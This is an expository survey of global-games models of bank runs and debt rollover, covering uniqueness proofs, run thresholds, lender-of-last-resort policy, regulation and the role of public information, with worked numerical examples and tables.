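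Kashyap, Tsomocos and Vardoulakis (2024), in *Optimal Bank Regulation in the Presence of Credit and Run Risk*, instead derive both the early liquidation value and the upper region within a richer model of a bank. Their depositors receive signals about what the loans would fetch if the bank called them in early. Good news can encourage running, because once the bank has used up its liquid assets, a higher liquidation value improves the chance that a person in line gets paid. Kashyap and colleagues still prove that the threshold is unique, and their proof requires only that good news favour waiting at the threshold.

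### Why the usual proof fails

When strategies are eliminated from the top down, a depositor with a high signal is assumed to stay if she would do so even when every depositor whose choice is still open runs. This is valid under strategic complementarity, because staying is then least attractive when all of them run. In this bank, as in Diamond's example, the incentive to run is strongest when withdrawals just exhaust the bank, at n = 1/r. The gain from running then falls from u(r) to u(r)/r as the line grows to include everyone. A depositor who expected everyone to run and then receives slightly better news may expect fewer people in line ahead of her, and so become more inclined to run.

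Many other models avoid this difficulty by assumption. Jean-Charles Rochet and Xavier Vives, for example, leave the decision to fund managers, whose rewards give them a stronger incentive to run whenever more of the others run. Goldstein and Pauzner kept the depositors' own payoffs and looked for a weaker property that would still give a unique equilibrium.

Let v(θ, n) be the gain from waiting instead of withdrawing. One-sided strategic complementarity means that v falls as withdrawals, n, increase whenever v is positive, but need not fall when v is negative. For any given θ, v can therefore change sign only once as n increases, from positive to negative.

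The proof begins with equilibria in which all patient depositors use the same switching point. For a depositor whose signal is exactly at that point, raising the signal and the switching point together does not change her belief about how many others will run, but it makes the project more likely to succeed, so waiting becomes more attractive. Her average gain from waiting is negative in the lower dominance region, rises between the two regions, and is positive in the upper one. It is therefore zero at exactly one signal, which is the only possible switching point.

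We must still check that depositors with other signals want to follow the rule. Suppose utility equals money, R is 4, r is 1.28, p(θ) equals θ, a quarter of depositors are impatient, and the noise is ±0.01. The switching point is then about 0.69. A depositor with that signal averages v over values of θ from 0.68 to 0.70, and the average is zero. A depositor with a signal of 0.688 averages v over values from 0.678 to 0.698. Her range leaves out the values above 0.698, where at least nine in ten patient depositors stay and waiting pays at least 1.1 more than running. It adds values below 0.68, where everybody runs and waiting pays 1 less than running. Her average is negative, so she runs. The argument works because v changes sign only once over the range, so a lower signal always replaces gains with losses.

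The rest of the proof rules out more erratic behaviour, such as running at middling signals and waiting at some lower ones. Suppose patient depositors wait at every signal above B, run just below B, and are indifferent again at a lower signal A. The average gain from waiting must then be zero at both A and B. As θ rises past B, depositors switch from all running to all waiting, so withdrawals fall as fast as the noise allows. Withdrawals can change no faster around A. Goldstein and Pauzner pair the values of θ that matter only to a depositor at B with those that matter only to one at A. In each pair, the project is weaker near A and withdrawals are at least as high. One-sided complementarity makes any gain from waiting smaller near A, and the slower change in withdrawals prolongs the losses. The average gain is therefore lower at A than at B, so the two cannot both be zero.

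This proof requires uniform noise, which gives every θ within range of a signal the same weight and sets the maximum rate at which withdrawals can change with θ. For many other noise distributions, Morris and Shin's weaker result shows that there is only one equilibrium with a common switching point, but it does not rule out erratic equilibria.

The theorem is also weaker than the one for the linear game, because it assumes more about depositors. Eliminating dominated strategies was enough to prove the linear result. Goldstein and Pauzner report that elimination shows that patient depositors must run below the threshold, but their proof that they all wait above it assumes that depositors correctly predict one another's strategies.

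They also assumed without proof that the threshold approaches a single value as the noise vanishes, which does not follow from the threshold being unique at every level of noise. Ahnert and Elamin (2019), in *Bank Runs, Portfolio Choice, and Liquidity Provision*, supplied the missing argument by showing that the threshold changes continuously with the noise.

### Calculating the threshold

With very little noise, a depositor at the switching point knows θ almost exactly but not how many others will run. She holds the Laplacian belief about the patient depositors, so n is equally likely to take any value from λ to 1. Since she is indifferent, the two columns of the payoff table must have the same average:

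∫ u(r) dn [λ to 1/r] + ∫ u(r)/(rn) dn [1/r to 1] = p(θ\*) × ∫ u(R(1 − rn)/(1 − n)) dn [λ to 1/r].

The first integral equals u(r)(1/r − λ) and the second equals u(r)(ln r)/r. Adding them and solving for p(θ\*) gives

p(θ\*) = u(r)(1 − λr + ln r) / (r × ∫ u(R(1 − rn)/(1 − n)) dn [λ to 1/r]).

Linear utility makes the formula easy to evaluate. A bank whose depositors did not mind risk would have no reason to offer r above 1, so the model needs risk aversion to explain the deposit contract. The threshold does not need it, because the formula applies to any r the bank happens to have promised. With u(c) = c and p(θ) = θ, the remaining integral has an exact solution and the formula becomes

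θ\* = (1 − λr + ln r) / (R[1 − λr − (r − 1) ln((1 − λ)r/(r − 1))]).

For λ = 0.25, R = 4 and r = 1.10, the numerator is 0.725 + 0.095 = 0.820 and the denominator is 4 × 0.514 = 2.056, so θ\* is 0.399. The table repeats the calculation for other payments. Its middle columns give the expected payoffs for a depositor at the switching point.

| Promised payment r | Running is dominant below | Average payoff from withdrawing | Average payoff from waiting if the project succeeds | Run threshold θ\* | Panic region |
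|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.250 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.250 | none |
| 1.10 | 0.284 | 1.09 | 2.74 | 0.399 | 0.115 wide |
| 1.28 | 0.353 | 1.24 | 1.79 | 0.692 | 0.339 wide |

At r = 1 the bank pays each depositor who withdraws exactly what it gets from liquidating one unit, so those who wait lose nothing when others leave. Depositors then have no reason to worry about whether others withdraw, and the two thresholds coincide. In Morris and Shin's bank, withdrawals harmed those who stayed because early liquidation was costly, whereas here they do so only because the bank promises to pay out more than a liquidated unit brings in.

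A higher promise raises the payoff from running, but the table shows that it lowers the payoff from waiting by much more. If only the impatient withdraw, raising r from 1 to 1.28 reduces what a patient depositor gets from a successful project by less than a tenth, from 4 to 3.63. If she thinks every number of runners is equally likely, the same change cuts her average payoff from waiting by more than half. Part of the reason is that the bank runs out of assets after fewer withdrawals. She puts the chance of this at 12 per cent when r is 1.10 and 29 per cent when r is 1.28.

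Risk aversion adds an effect in the opposite direction. When the bank cannot pay everyone, a higher r means that fewer people get paid, which makes trying to withdraw riskier. Goldstein and Pauzner prove that this effect is the weaker one if the noise is small enough, so the threshold rises with r.

Since θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the threshold is also the probability of a run. This probability is 25 per cent at r = 1, 40 per cent at 1.10 and 69 per cent at 1.28. These figures are high because the project in this example fails half the time on average, and they are useful only for comparing one promise with another. A run becomes certain at a promise of about 1.43. According to Ahnert and Elamin, patient depositors who trusted one another completely would always withdraw only once the payment reached R/(1 + λ(R − 1)), which is 2.29 here. Mistrust therefore rules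 out many promises that the bank could otherwise afford.

### How much the bank should promise

If the bank could see which depositors were impatient, it would have no runs to worry about and would raise the early payment until the last unit it liquidated was worth as much to the impatient as to the patient. Goldstein and Pauzner call the resulting payment the first best. It is above 1 because they assume relative risk aversion above 1, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in consumption reduces the value of a further unit by more than 1 per cent.

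When a bank cannot see its depositors' needs, a higher r also causes runs at more values of θ, and each run does more harm because a larger share of depositors get nothing. The best r is therefore always below the first-best payment.

It is less obvious whether the best payment is above 1. At r = 1 the deposit insures nobody, and a small increase in r brings a clear benefit because the gap between what patient and impatient people consume is at its widest. The extra runs do almost no harm at first, because they happen at values of θ where the project is worth barely more to depositors than the cash from liquidating it. But in the lower dominance region, where a run would happen anyway, a payment above 1 harms depositors by turning a certain return of one unit into a lottery. Goldstein and Pauzner conclude that banks make people better off as long as this region is not too large, meaning that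 projects are usually worth keeping to the end.

This proves that some insurance is worthwhile, but the benefit could be small. To show how large it can be, the next example keeps λ = 0.25 and R = 4 and uses u(c) = c/(c + 0.5), which meets the conditions on risk aversion. It also sets p(θ) = θ^0.05, so the project succeeds 95 per cent of the time on average. The formulas then give the following results.

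| Arrangement | Probability of a run | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Investing alone | none | 0.8016 |
| Bank promising 1.00 | 0.3% | 0.8017 |
| Bank promising 1.03 | 1.3% | 0.8022 |
| Bank promising 1.05 | 2.9% | 0.8015 |
| Bank promising 1.10 | 20% | 0.7789 |
| First best, paying 1.48 | none, by assumption | 0.8086 |

The best promise is about 1.03, and it achieves less than a tenth of the first-best gain. If the bank promised 1.05, people would already do slightly better without it. A bank that promised the first-best payment of 1.48 would suffer a run every time. Other utility functions and risks would give different figures, but the example shows how narrow the range of useful promises can be when depositors have no protection against runs.

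Even at a promise of 1.00, the bank does marginally better than people investing alone, because runs are useful in this model. Depositors withdraw when they learn that the project's chance of success is below 75 per cent, preferring the certain unit from liquidation to the risk of getting nothing.

### Whether a better contract exists

Goldstein and Pauzner considered only contracts that promise a fixed early payment and keep everything else in the project. Elamin (2013), in *On the Non-Optimality of a Diamond-Dybvig Contract in the Goldstein-Pauzner Environment*, objected that Goldstein and Pauzner's project can fail, whereas Diamond and Dybvig's could not, so patient depositors who dislike risk would also want some protection against failure. The original contract is best only if marginal utility at zero is low, meaning that people do not mind very much having nothing.

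In Elamin's example, R = 2, the project has a 70 per cent chance of success, a tenth of depositors are impatient and utility is 1 − e^(−c). The ideal plan pays the impatient 1.078 and guarantees the patient 0.568 even if the project fails. The objection also applies to the calculation in the table above, where a person investing alone would do better to keep about 6 per cent of her money out of the project at date 1, so that she had something left if it failed.

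With other utility functions that meet all of Goldstein and Pauzner's conditions, the ideal plan pays the impatient no more than 1, so a run does not threaten the bank. A bank in this setting is therefore vulnerable to runs if, and only if, it pays the impatient more than they could have had by themselves.

In Ahnert and Elamin's model, the bank protects patient depositors in this way by liquidating part of the project at date 1 and holding the proceeds as safe assets. It holds more of these assets when the outlook is worse. Waiting then pays something even if the project fails, so the run threshold is lower for any given r. Because runs are now less of a threat, the bank promises a higher r, which pushes the threshold back up. Depositors are better off overall, but the effect on the number of runs is less clear.

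A bank could also reduce the payment to each new arrival as the line grows. Edward Green and Ping Lin, and separately James Peck and Karl Shell, studied contracts of this kind, and in Green and Lin's model runs disappear. Goldstein and Pauzner reply that real banks do not offer such contracts. They suggest that a bank free to vary its payments could pretend the line was long and keep the difference, whereas a bank that owes a fixed sum must pay it or fail.

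Deposit insurance would stop the panics but would also change r. Goldstein and Pauzner point out that an insured bank does not bear the full cost of a run on itself, so it promises a higher r than is good for society. In principle, their model can be used to weigh this harm against the benefit of avoiding panics, which a model with several equilibria cannot, but they left the calculation to others.

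### Panic and fundamentals in the same run

Friedman and Schwartz attributed many runs to panic, while Gorton found that panics followed bad economic news. Goldstein and Pauzner argue that both can be right about the same run. We can check this claim at particular values of θ in the linear example with r = 1.28.

If all the patient depositors in a bank with θ = 0.60 waited, each would expect 0.60 × 3.63 = 2.18, more than the 1.28 from withdrawing. Instead they all run, and each receives 1 on average. This is a panic run, because they would have stayed had they expected the others to stay. It is also a consequence of the bank's fundamentals, because they would have stayed if θ had been 0.70. At θ = 0.30, by contrast, waiting would bring only 1.09 even if nobody else ran, so depositors withdraw whatever they expect the others to do.

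Running can be the right choice for each depositor even when liquidation is wasteful. At θ = 0.30 the project is still worth 1.2 per unit on average, more than the 1 it yields at date 1, and a bank that had promised 1.00 would have kept its patient depositors. Liquidation is the better use of the money only when θ is below 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.353 the run is not a panic, but depositors leave because the bank promised 1.28.

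The claim therefore holds, given what Goldstein and Pauzner mean by panic. Everyone in their model acts sensibly, and runs have a cause. When there is very little noise, anyone who knew θ could predict every run. Panic in this sense is not a random change of mood, because no equilibrium of the model lets depositors ignore their signals and react to a sunspot instead.

The model explains why a run might look like a change of mood. Every patient depositor withdraws once θ falls just below the threshold, though none would just above it. A fall in θ from 0.70 to 0.68 lowers the project's expected return only from 2.80 to 2.72, yet it is enough to make them all withdraw. Observers could easily conclude that such a small change had not caused the run.

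The same feature makes the theory hard to test. Goldstein (2010), in *Fundamentals or Panic*, argues that a link between crises and weak fundamentals is not evidence against panic. The link isn't evidence for panic either, because runs would still begin below some value of θ if depositors cared only about the project and not about one another. The threshold would be 0.353 instead of 0.692, but nobody can measure θ on that scale, so a record of runs at weak banks fits both accounts. Gorton's finding that panics followed a threshold in business failures also fits both.

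Evidence that runs are more common at banks that promise more would not be enough to show that depositors run because they expect others to, since a higher r raises both the lower bound and the run threshold. It raises the run threshold much more: between r = 1.10 and r = 1.28, the lower bound rises by 0.07 and the run threshold by 0.29. A test therefore has to look for effects too large to come from each depositor's own stake in the project.

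Correia and colleagues use a similar model to sort banks by outcome. In it, a bank pays withdrawals from its cash and suspends payment once the cash is gone. Some solvent banks lie below the run threshold and fail only because of the run. Others lie above it and survive, although a run could have destroyed them if depositors had known the fundamental exactly and expected a run. The threshold rises when a bank has more deposits to repay or less cash. One bank can therefore fail while another with equally good loans survives, which a theory based only on loan quality would not predict.

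The claim that fundamentals decide the outcome holds only if there is an upper dominance region, or one of the assumptions that replace it, and depositors rely mainly on private signals whose accuracy they know. If that accuracy is ambiguous, runs become more likely in this model, according to *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023).

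## Lenders who must roll over a bank's debt

Besides taking household deposits, banks borrow from money market funds, companies and other banks, often for a few days or weeks, to finance loans that last for years. When one of these debts falls due, the lender can roll it over, which means lending the money again, or take the money back. If enough lenders refuse to roll over, the bank fails much as it would in a run by depositors. Models of this decision often use simpler payoffs than Goldstein and Pauzner's, so the formula for the run threshold fits on one line and the effects of reserves, capital and information are easier to trace.

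### The rollover game

Morris and Shin modelled the decision to roll over a loan in 2004, and *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* restates their game. Many lenders hold a loan secured on collateral. A lender who refuses to roll over takes collateral worth c, between 0 and 1. A lender who rolls over receives 1 if the borrower's project succeeds and nothing if it fails. The project succeeds if the share of lenders who refuse, n, is below θ, so θ measures how many refusals the borrower can withstand. If lenders know θ exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, there is one equilibrium in which everyone rolls over and another in which everyone refuses.

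Now give each lender a signal x = θ + ε, where the noise ε is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and assume a flat prior. Suppose every lender refuses after a signal below x*. The share of signals below x* is Φ((x* − θ)/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This share falls as θ rises, so the project fails at every θ up to the value θ* at which the share refusing equals θ itself:

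Φ((x* − θ*)/σ) = θ*.

A lender whose signal is exactly x* must be indifferent, so she must give success a probability of c. She believes that θ is normally distributed around x*, and the project succeeds if θ is above θ*. Her condition is therefore

Φ((x* − θ*)/σ) = c.

The left-hand sides are the same because both measure the chance that a lender's noise is below x* − θ*. It follows that

θ* = c and x* = c + σ × Φ⁻¹(c),

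where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.7) is 0.524, because 70 per cent of a normal distribution lies below a point 0.524 standard deviations above its mean.

| Collateral value c | Run threshold θ* | Switching point x* if σ = 0.1 | Switching point x* if σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.248 | 0.195 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.752 | 0.805 |
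| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.028 | 1.156 |

Noisier signals move the switching point but not the run threshold. If c = 0.7 and σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the switching point rises from 0.752 to 0.805 and the run threshold stays at 0.7. If lenders still switched at 0.752, fewer of them would refuse to roll over at θ = 0.7, because their signals would be more spread out, and the run threshold would fall to about 0.67. But a lender with a signal of 0.752 would then give the project only a 67 per cent chance of success, and she needs 70 per cent to give up the collateral. Lenders therefore require higher signals before they roll over. When the switching point reaches 0.805, 70 per cent of signals again fall below it at θ = 0.7. The run threshold stays exactly the same only if lenders know how noisy their signals are.

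Every crisis at a θ between 0 and c is a panic run, since all the lenders would have received 1 if they had all rolled over. Better collateral makes such crises more likely because it makes refusing to roll over more attractive. With c at 0.9, a lender refuses even after a signal of 1.02, although her best estimate is that the project would survive if everyone refused.

This effect of collateral depends on the assumption that a lender who rolls over gets nothing if the project fails. Lenders leave because of the part of the collateral's value that they would lose by waiting. With other fixed payoffs, the run threshold is the loss from rolling over if the project fails, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from rolling over if it succeeds. Suppose collateral is worth 0.7 now and a lender who rolls over would recover 0.5 after a failure. She then risks 0.2 to gain 0.3, and the threshold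 falls from 0.7 to 0.4.

### Solvent but illiquid banks

In 1873 Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, argued that a central bank should lend in a crisis to banks that are illiquid but solvent. Such a bank cannot raise enough cash today, although its assets will eventually pay more than it owes. Critics later argued that modern markets had made this advice obsolete, because other banks would lend to any solvent bank. Rochet and Vives (2004), in *Coordination Failures and the Lender of Last Resort*, used a global game to defend Bagehot's advice.

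Their model leaves the decision to fund managers, each of whom loses a little by withdrawing and more by leaving money in a bank that fails. A manager withdraws if he thinks the probability of failure is above γ, the ratio of the smaller loss to the larger. His decision does not depend on how much each creditor recovers from a failed bank. More withdrawals can only make failure more likely, so strategic complementarity holds throughout.

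Let a bank hold loans L and cash M, and let it owe short-term debt D. The fundamental θ is now the amount that each unit of loans will eventually pay. The bank is solvent if θL + M is at least D, which means that θ is at least (D − M)/L. If a share n of the debt leaves and the cash does not cover it, the bank has to sell loans. To raise one unit of cash it must give up loans worth 1 + ℓ, where ℓ is the fire-sale loss. The bank survives if its remaining loans cover its remaining debt:

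θL − (1 + ℓ)(nD − M) ≥ (1 − n)D.

A manager at the switching point gives failure a probability of γ. By the same reasoning as in the rollover game, when signals are very precise a share 1 − γ of managers withdraws at the run threshold. Putting n = 1 − γ into the survival condition gives

θ* = [D − M + ℓ((1 − γ)D − M)] / L,

provided that M is below (1 − γ)D. Banks between (D − M)/L and θ* are solvent but illiquid. This band has a width of ℓ((1 − γ)D − M)/L.

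For example, a bank might have 100 in loans, 10 in cash and 100 in short-term debt, so its owners have put in 10 of capital. It is solvent if θ is at least 0.90, but with ℓ at 0.25 and γ at 0.2, it survives only if θ is above 1.075. If θ is 1.05, nearly all the managers withdraw, and the bank needs 90 on top of its cash. Its loans would pay 105 at maturity but fetch only 84 today, so it fails. If everyone had stayed, the bank would have repaid them all and had 15 left.

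The next table changes one feature of this bank at a time.

| Change | Solvent above | Survives above | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 1.075 | 0.175 |
| 10 moved from loans into cash | 0.889 | 1.056 | 0.167 |
| 10 of debt replaced by capital | 0.800 | 0.955 | 0.155 |
| Fire-sale loss of 0.50 instead of 0.25 | 0.900 | 1.250 | 0.350 |
| Managers tolerate a 50% risk of failure instead of 20% | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

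Capital lowers the run threshold mostly by making the bank solvent at lower returns, and it narrows the band only a little. Cash can close the band completely, but this bank would need 80, leaving only 30 of its 110 for lending. The band also disappears if the fire-sale loss is zero, however little cash the bank holds. This is why Bagehot's remedy can be much cheaper than large reserves. If θ = 1.05 and the central bank lends the bank the 90 it needs, the loans pay 105 at maturity, the central bank gets its money back and the owners keep 15.

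Morris and Shin (2016), in *Illiquidity Component of Credit Risk*, use a similar division to measure risk. They define illiquidity risk as the probability that a run will destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived, and insolvency risk is the rest of the bank's credit risk. If θ in the example is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.80 and 1.30, insolvency risk is 20 per cent and illiquidity risk is 35 per cent. Someone who looked only at loan quality would miss the illiquidity risk, which is the larger of the two. Morris and Shin find that illiquidity risk falls as a bank's liquidity ratio rises, which agrees with the effect of cash in the table.

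### What a lender of last resort has to know

Rochet and Vives assume that the central bank can see θ, so it can lend to every solvent bank and no insolvent one. Li and Ma (2018), in *Contagious Bank Runs and Dealer of Last Resort*, object that this is hardest in a crisis, when illiquid and insolvent banks both sell assets to meet withdrawals. They extend Rochet and Vives's model to many banks and assume that neither the central bank nor the buyers of these assets can tell which banks are insolvent.

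Buyers then offer a price that reflects average loan quality, so a solvent bank gets less than its loans are worth. The fire-sale loss ℓ, which Rochet and Vives took as given, now depends on the runs. Creditors run because they expect a low price, and the price is low because runs force solvent banks to sell alongside insolvent ones.

The model still has a single equilibrium as long as everyone knows the general state of the economy. Li and Ma then suppose that nobody knows whether that state is good or bad. Buyers who see many runs conclude that it is probably bad and cut their offers, which causes runs at more banks. In the example above, an increase in ℓ from 0.25 to 0.50 would bring down every bank with a θ between 1.075 and 1.250. Few runs and a high price can justify each other, and so can many runs and a low price. Multiple equilibria therefore return for banks that sell to the same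 buyers, even though creditors have private signals about their own banks and each bank taken alone has a single threshold.

Li and Ma propose that the central bank act as a dealer of last resort. It would promise in advance to buy bank assets, rather than lend to particular banks, and would pay a price based on the assets' long-run value however many runs occurred. It would not need to know which banks were solvent. It would lose money on some purchases and make money on others, and Li and Ma calculate an expected cost of zero. The standing offer would prevent the spiral between asset prices and runs, although individual solvent banks could still fail.

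This policy needs less information than Bagehot's, but the central bank must still estimate what the assets will be worth on average. Li and Ma's pricing rule assumes that the assets' performance returns to normal in the long run. If a fall in prices turned out to be permanent, the central bank would have overpaid for every asset it bought.

### When poorer information causes more crises

In the rollover game, the precision of lenders' signals has no effect on the run threshold. *Information Quality and Crises in Regime-Change Games* (Iachan and Nenov, 2014) shows that this is a special case. Let a(θ) be what a lender gains by rolling over if the bank survives, and b(θ) what she loses by rolling over if it fails. In the rollover game these are constants, 1 − c and c. In general, a may rise with θ, because a stronger bank pays more, and b may fall with θ, because a failed bank with better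 assets leaves more to recover.

With a flat prior, noisier signals raise the run threshold if and only if

E[|b′(θ)| × (θ* − θ); θ < θ*] > E[|a′(θ)| × (θ − θ*); θ > θ*].

Here b′ and a′ are the rates at which b and a change with θ. Both averages use the beliefs of a lender at the switching point. The left one covers only values of θ at which the bank fails, and the right one only values at which it survives. The condition compares two effects of noise. Noise makes the lender put more weight on the bank being very weak, which increases the loss she expects from rolling over if b is sensitive to θ. It also makes her put more weight on the bank being very strong, which increases the gain she expects if a is sensitive to θ.

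A small calculation shows both directions. Let c be 0.5, let the bank fail if the share refusing is at least θ, and let the noise be equally likely to take any value between −δ and δ. A lender at the switching point then gives survival a probability of θ*, and if the bank survives she expects θ to be θ*(1 + δ) on average. Suppose a surviving bank pays 0.5 + θ and a failed one pays nothing. Rolling over gains θ in the first case and loses 0.5 in the second, so she is indifferent when

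θ* × θ*(1 + δ) = 0.5(1 − θ*).

With almost no noise the solution is 0.50, and with δ = 0.2 it is 0.47. The table compares these solutions with those for two other sets of payoffs.

| Payment if the bank survives | Payment if it fails | Run threshold with almost no noise | Run threshold with noise of ±0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 + θ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 1 | θ/2 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

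Goldstein and Pauzner's bank resembles the second row, because the payoff from waiting depends on θ only if the bank survives. Iachan and Nenov therefore find that more precise signals make runs more likely in that model. By contrast, poorer information makes a currency crisis more likely, because speculators gain more from a successful attack when the economy is weaker, while a failed attack costs them a fixed amount.

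In Iachan and Nenov's example of a rollover crisis, payoffs vary with fundamentals whether or not the bank fails. The bank's loans are more likely to pay if an insider monitors the borrowers, but monitoring is worthwhile for the insider only if enough lenders stay. Better fundamentals improve the loans' chances at least as much with monitoring as without it. Even so, poorer information need not reduce crises, because the lender's beliefs also matter. If a few refusals are enough to bring down the bank, a lender at the switching point thinks failure is likely and gives more weight to the payoffs in that case. Iachan and Nenov show that, for small amounts of normally distributed noise, poorer information is therefore more likely to raise the run threshold when credit markets are already fragile.

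Precise signals also help people to leave weak banks and stay with strong ones, which Iachan and Nenov count as a direct benefit. Whether better information is good on balance depends on how that benefit compares with the harm from any extra runs, but their condition determines only how the run threshold moves. The second row alone therefore doesn't show that regulators should keep depositors badly informed.

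### Regulation based on the run threshold

A regulator who used the formula for θ* to work out how much cash or capital would make a bank safe would get very different answers depending on γ. The bank in the example needs 80 in cash to close the band if γ is 0.2, but 50 if γ is 0.5. Rochet and Vives assume the managers' costs, and therefore γ, instead of deriving them from what the bank pays its creditors.

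Kashyap and colleagues regard the fixed γ in Rochet and Vives's model as a serious fault in a theory of regulation. In the model, the interest rate adds to the bank's debt but does not directly affect a manager's reason to run. If a bank offered more interest to lenders who stayed, real lenders would have a better reason to wait, but γ would not change. Rules on capital and liquidity change the rates that banks offer, so a model with a fixed γ leaves out part of the rules' effect on runs and on depositors' welfare.

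The assumption is useful because it preserves strategic complementarity, so the standard proof applies, and because it gives a formula that shows the effect of each part of the balance sheet. It also let Li and Ma add many banks and a market price. The directions of the effects in the table do not depend on the exact value of γ, as long as the band exists. The model is therefore more reliable on whether cash or capital helps than on how much of either a bank should hold.

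Kashyap and colleagues derive the run threshold from depositors' own payoffs, in a model where the bank chooses its capital, liquid assets, loans and interest rates. The banker must pay to monitor borrowers, who would otherwise claim that their projects had failed and repay nothing. She does this only if she expects enough profit from the loans that remain after withdrawals. Depositors may therefore run on a bank with enough liquid resources to pay them all at once, because they expect the banker to stop monitoring. A rule meant to prevent runs by making a bank hold more cash could cause one if it destroys the bank's profits.

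The banker in this model ignores part of the harm that runs do to depositors and borrowers. This distorts her mix of deposits and capital, her mix of loans and liquid assets, and the amount she lends. Kashyap and colleagues find that no single rule corrects all three. Capital and liquidity requirements both reduce the risk of a run, but they also restrict lending. Regulators need a third instrument, such as a tax or subsidy on deposits or loans, to bring lending to the right level.

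The best policy depends on the weight a regulator gives to savers and borrowers, not only on how far it lowers the run threshold. A regulator who gives more weight to savers would have the bank hold more capital and more liquid assets and lend less. One who gives more weight to borrowers would also require more capital, but would let the bank hold fewer liquid assets so that it could lend more.

These rules are for a single bank, but money that leaves one bank may go to another. *Too Big to Fail, Too Small to Survive* extends the global game to depositors who can move their money among a large national bank, smaller regional banks and a risk-free asset. If depositors think the national bank is slightly safer, they move their money there in a crisis, which strengthens it and weakens the others. A small shock can then set off withdrawals at many regional banks, even if the banks have not lent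 to one another.

Rochet and Vives's formula illustrates how this can start. If 10 of deposits moves, in cash, between two copies of the bank in the example, the run threshold falls from 1.075 to 1.070 at the bank that receives the money and rises to 1.080 at the bank that loses it. The gap is small, but it gives other depositors a reason to follow. *Too Big to Fail, Too Small to Survive* concludes that regulators who rely on models of a single bank will tend to make national banks stronger than they need to be, because deposits already flow to those banks in a crisis.

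## What happens when depositors share information

In the simplest models so far, depositors and lenders learn about a bank only from private signals. In practice, they also read the same news, see the same share price and hear about the same queue. Information that everyone has, and knows everyone else has, restores some of the common knowledge that global games removed. Whether it also restores multiple equilibria depends on the source of the information.

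### How precise private signals must be

Take the linear game again, in which staying pays θ + s − 1 and withdrawing pays 0, but replace the flat prior with a normal one. Before seeing her own signal, every depositor believes that θ has mean y and precision η. Her private signal x has precision ξ, so her best estimate of θ is the weighted average

ρ = (ηy + ξx) / (η + ξ).

The number y can be an old belief that everyone shares or a news report that everyone has just read.

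Suppose all depositors withdraw when their estimates are below a cutoff ρ\*. With a flat prior, a depositor exactly at the cutoff expects half the others to withdraw. Now she expects a share Φ(√γ(ρ\* − y)) to do so, where

γ = η²(η + ξ) / (ξ(η + 2ξ)).

If her estimate is above y, her private signal must have been better than the public news. The same news pulls other people's estimates towards y, so most of them are probably less optimistic than she is. She is indifferent when

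ρ\* = Φ(√γ(ρ\* − y)).

Both sides rise with ρ\*. They can be equal only once if the right side never rises faster than the left, and its steepest slope is √(γ/2π). Morris and Shin therefore find a single equilibrium, whatever the value of y, if γ is at most 2π. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* restates this as a minimum for private precision:

ξ > η(η − 2π + √(η² + 12πη + 4π²)) / (8π).

For η = 2 the square root is 10.90, and the bound is 2 × (2 − 6.28 + 10.90)/25.13 = 0.53. The table shows the solutions on either side of the bound when y is 0.5.

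| Private precision ξ | γ (limit 6.28) | Cutoffs for the estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 9.35 | 0.13, 0.50 and 0.87 |
| 0.56 | 5.86 | 0.50 |
| 1.10 | 2.68 | 0.50 |

When private signals have a precision of 0.37, 9 per cent of patient depositors withdraw on average in one equilibrium and 91 per cent in another. At that precision, several equilibria exist only if the public news, y, lies between about 0.47 and 0.53. Outside that range, the news favours one action so strongly that only one cutoff remains.

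The bound rises roughly with the square of the public precision η once η is large. It is 0.53 for η = 2, 38 for η = 20 and about 3,300 for η = 200. A private signal about a quarter as precise as the public one meets the bound when η = 2, but it must be about sixteen times as precise when η = 200. Hélène Rey, in a comment published with Morris and Shin's paper, pointed out that an economist could not tell how many equilibria there were from the ratio of the two precisions alone. She also found it odd that economies with the most accurate public information should be the most prone to multiple equilibria.

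### Why public news has such a large effect

Bad public news lowers each depositor's estimate of θ. It also leads her to expect lower estimates from others, so she needs a higher estimate than before to stay. The next table shows the two effects separately when η is 2 and the public expectation falls from 0.50 to 0.45.

| Private precision ξ | Fall in a depositor's own estimate | Rise in the estimate she needs to stay |
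|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 1.10 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.011 |

The middle column shows the effect justified by the content of the news alone, and the last column shows the effect due entirely to coordination. Morris and Shin argue that traders who seem to overreact to a central banker's bland announcement may be behaving rationally, because they learn from it what other traders have heard.

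Morris and Shin find the same effect among lenders who roll over debt. In a version of the rollover game where everyone knows yesterday's θ exactly, a fall in yesterday's θ raises today's run threshold. When the borrower is close to collapse, the probability of a crisis rises about 1.66 times as fast as it would with a fixed threshold.

In the discussion of Morris and Shin's paper, Michael Woodford objected that public news has a very large effect only if γ is large, which puts the model close to having several equilibria anyway. The table supports his objection: the effect is dramatic at a private precision of 0.56, just above the bound, and small at 10. But the direction of the effect is the same away from the bound, so researchers can test whether, for a given true θ, more people run when the public expectation was lower. Morris and Shin suggested dividing the variables in Gorton's study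 of panics into those that depositors could see at the time and those they could not, since the visible ones should matter more.

### Prices that pool private signals

Andrew Atkeson, the other commentator on Morris and Shin's paper, asked what happens when depositors can see market prices. If θ determines whether a bank will suffer a run, the bank's share price should be low when a run is coming and high otherwise. Every depositor could look up the price and would have no reason to act on her own signal. The argument for a single switching point would then fail, so anyone defending it must explain why the price does not reveal the outcome.

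Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices* (2006), studied a price that reveals θ only in part. Their game has the structure of the rollover game, with an added public signal. Let σ be the standard deviation of the private noise and τ that of the public noise. With an otherwise flat prior, there is one equilibrium for every value of the public signal if

σ ≤ τ²√(2π).

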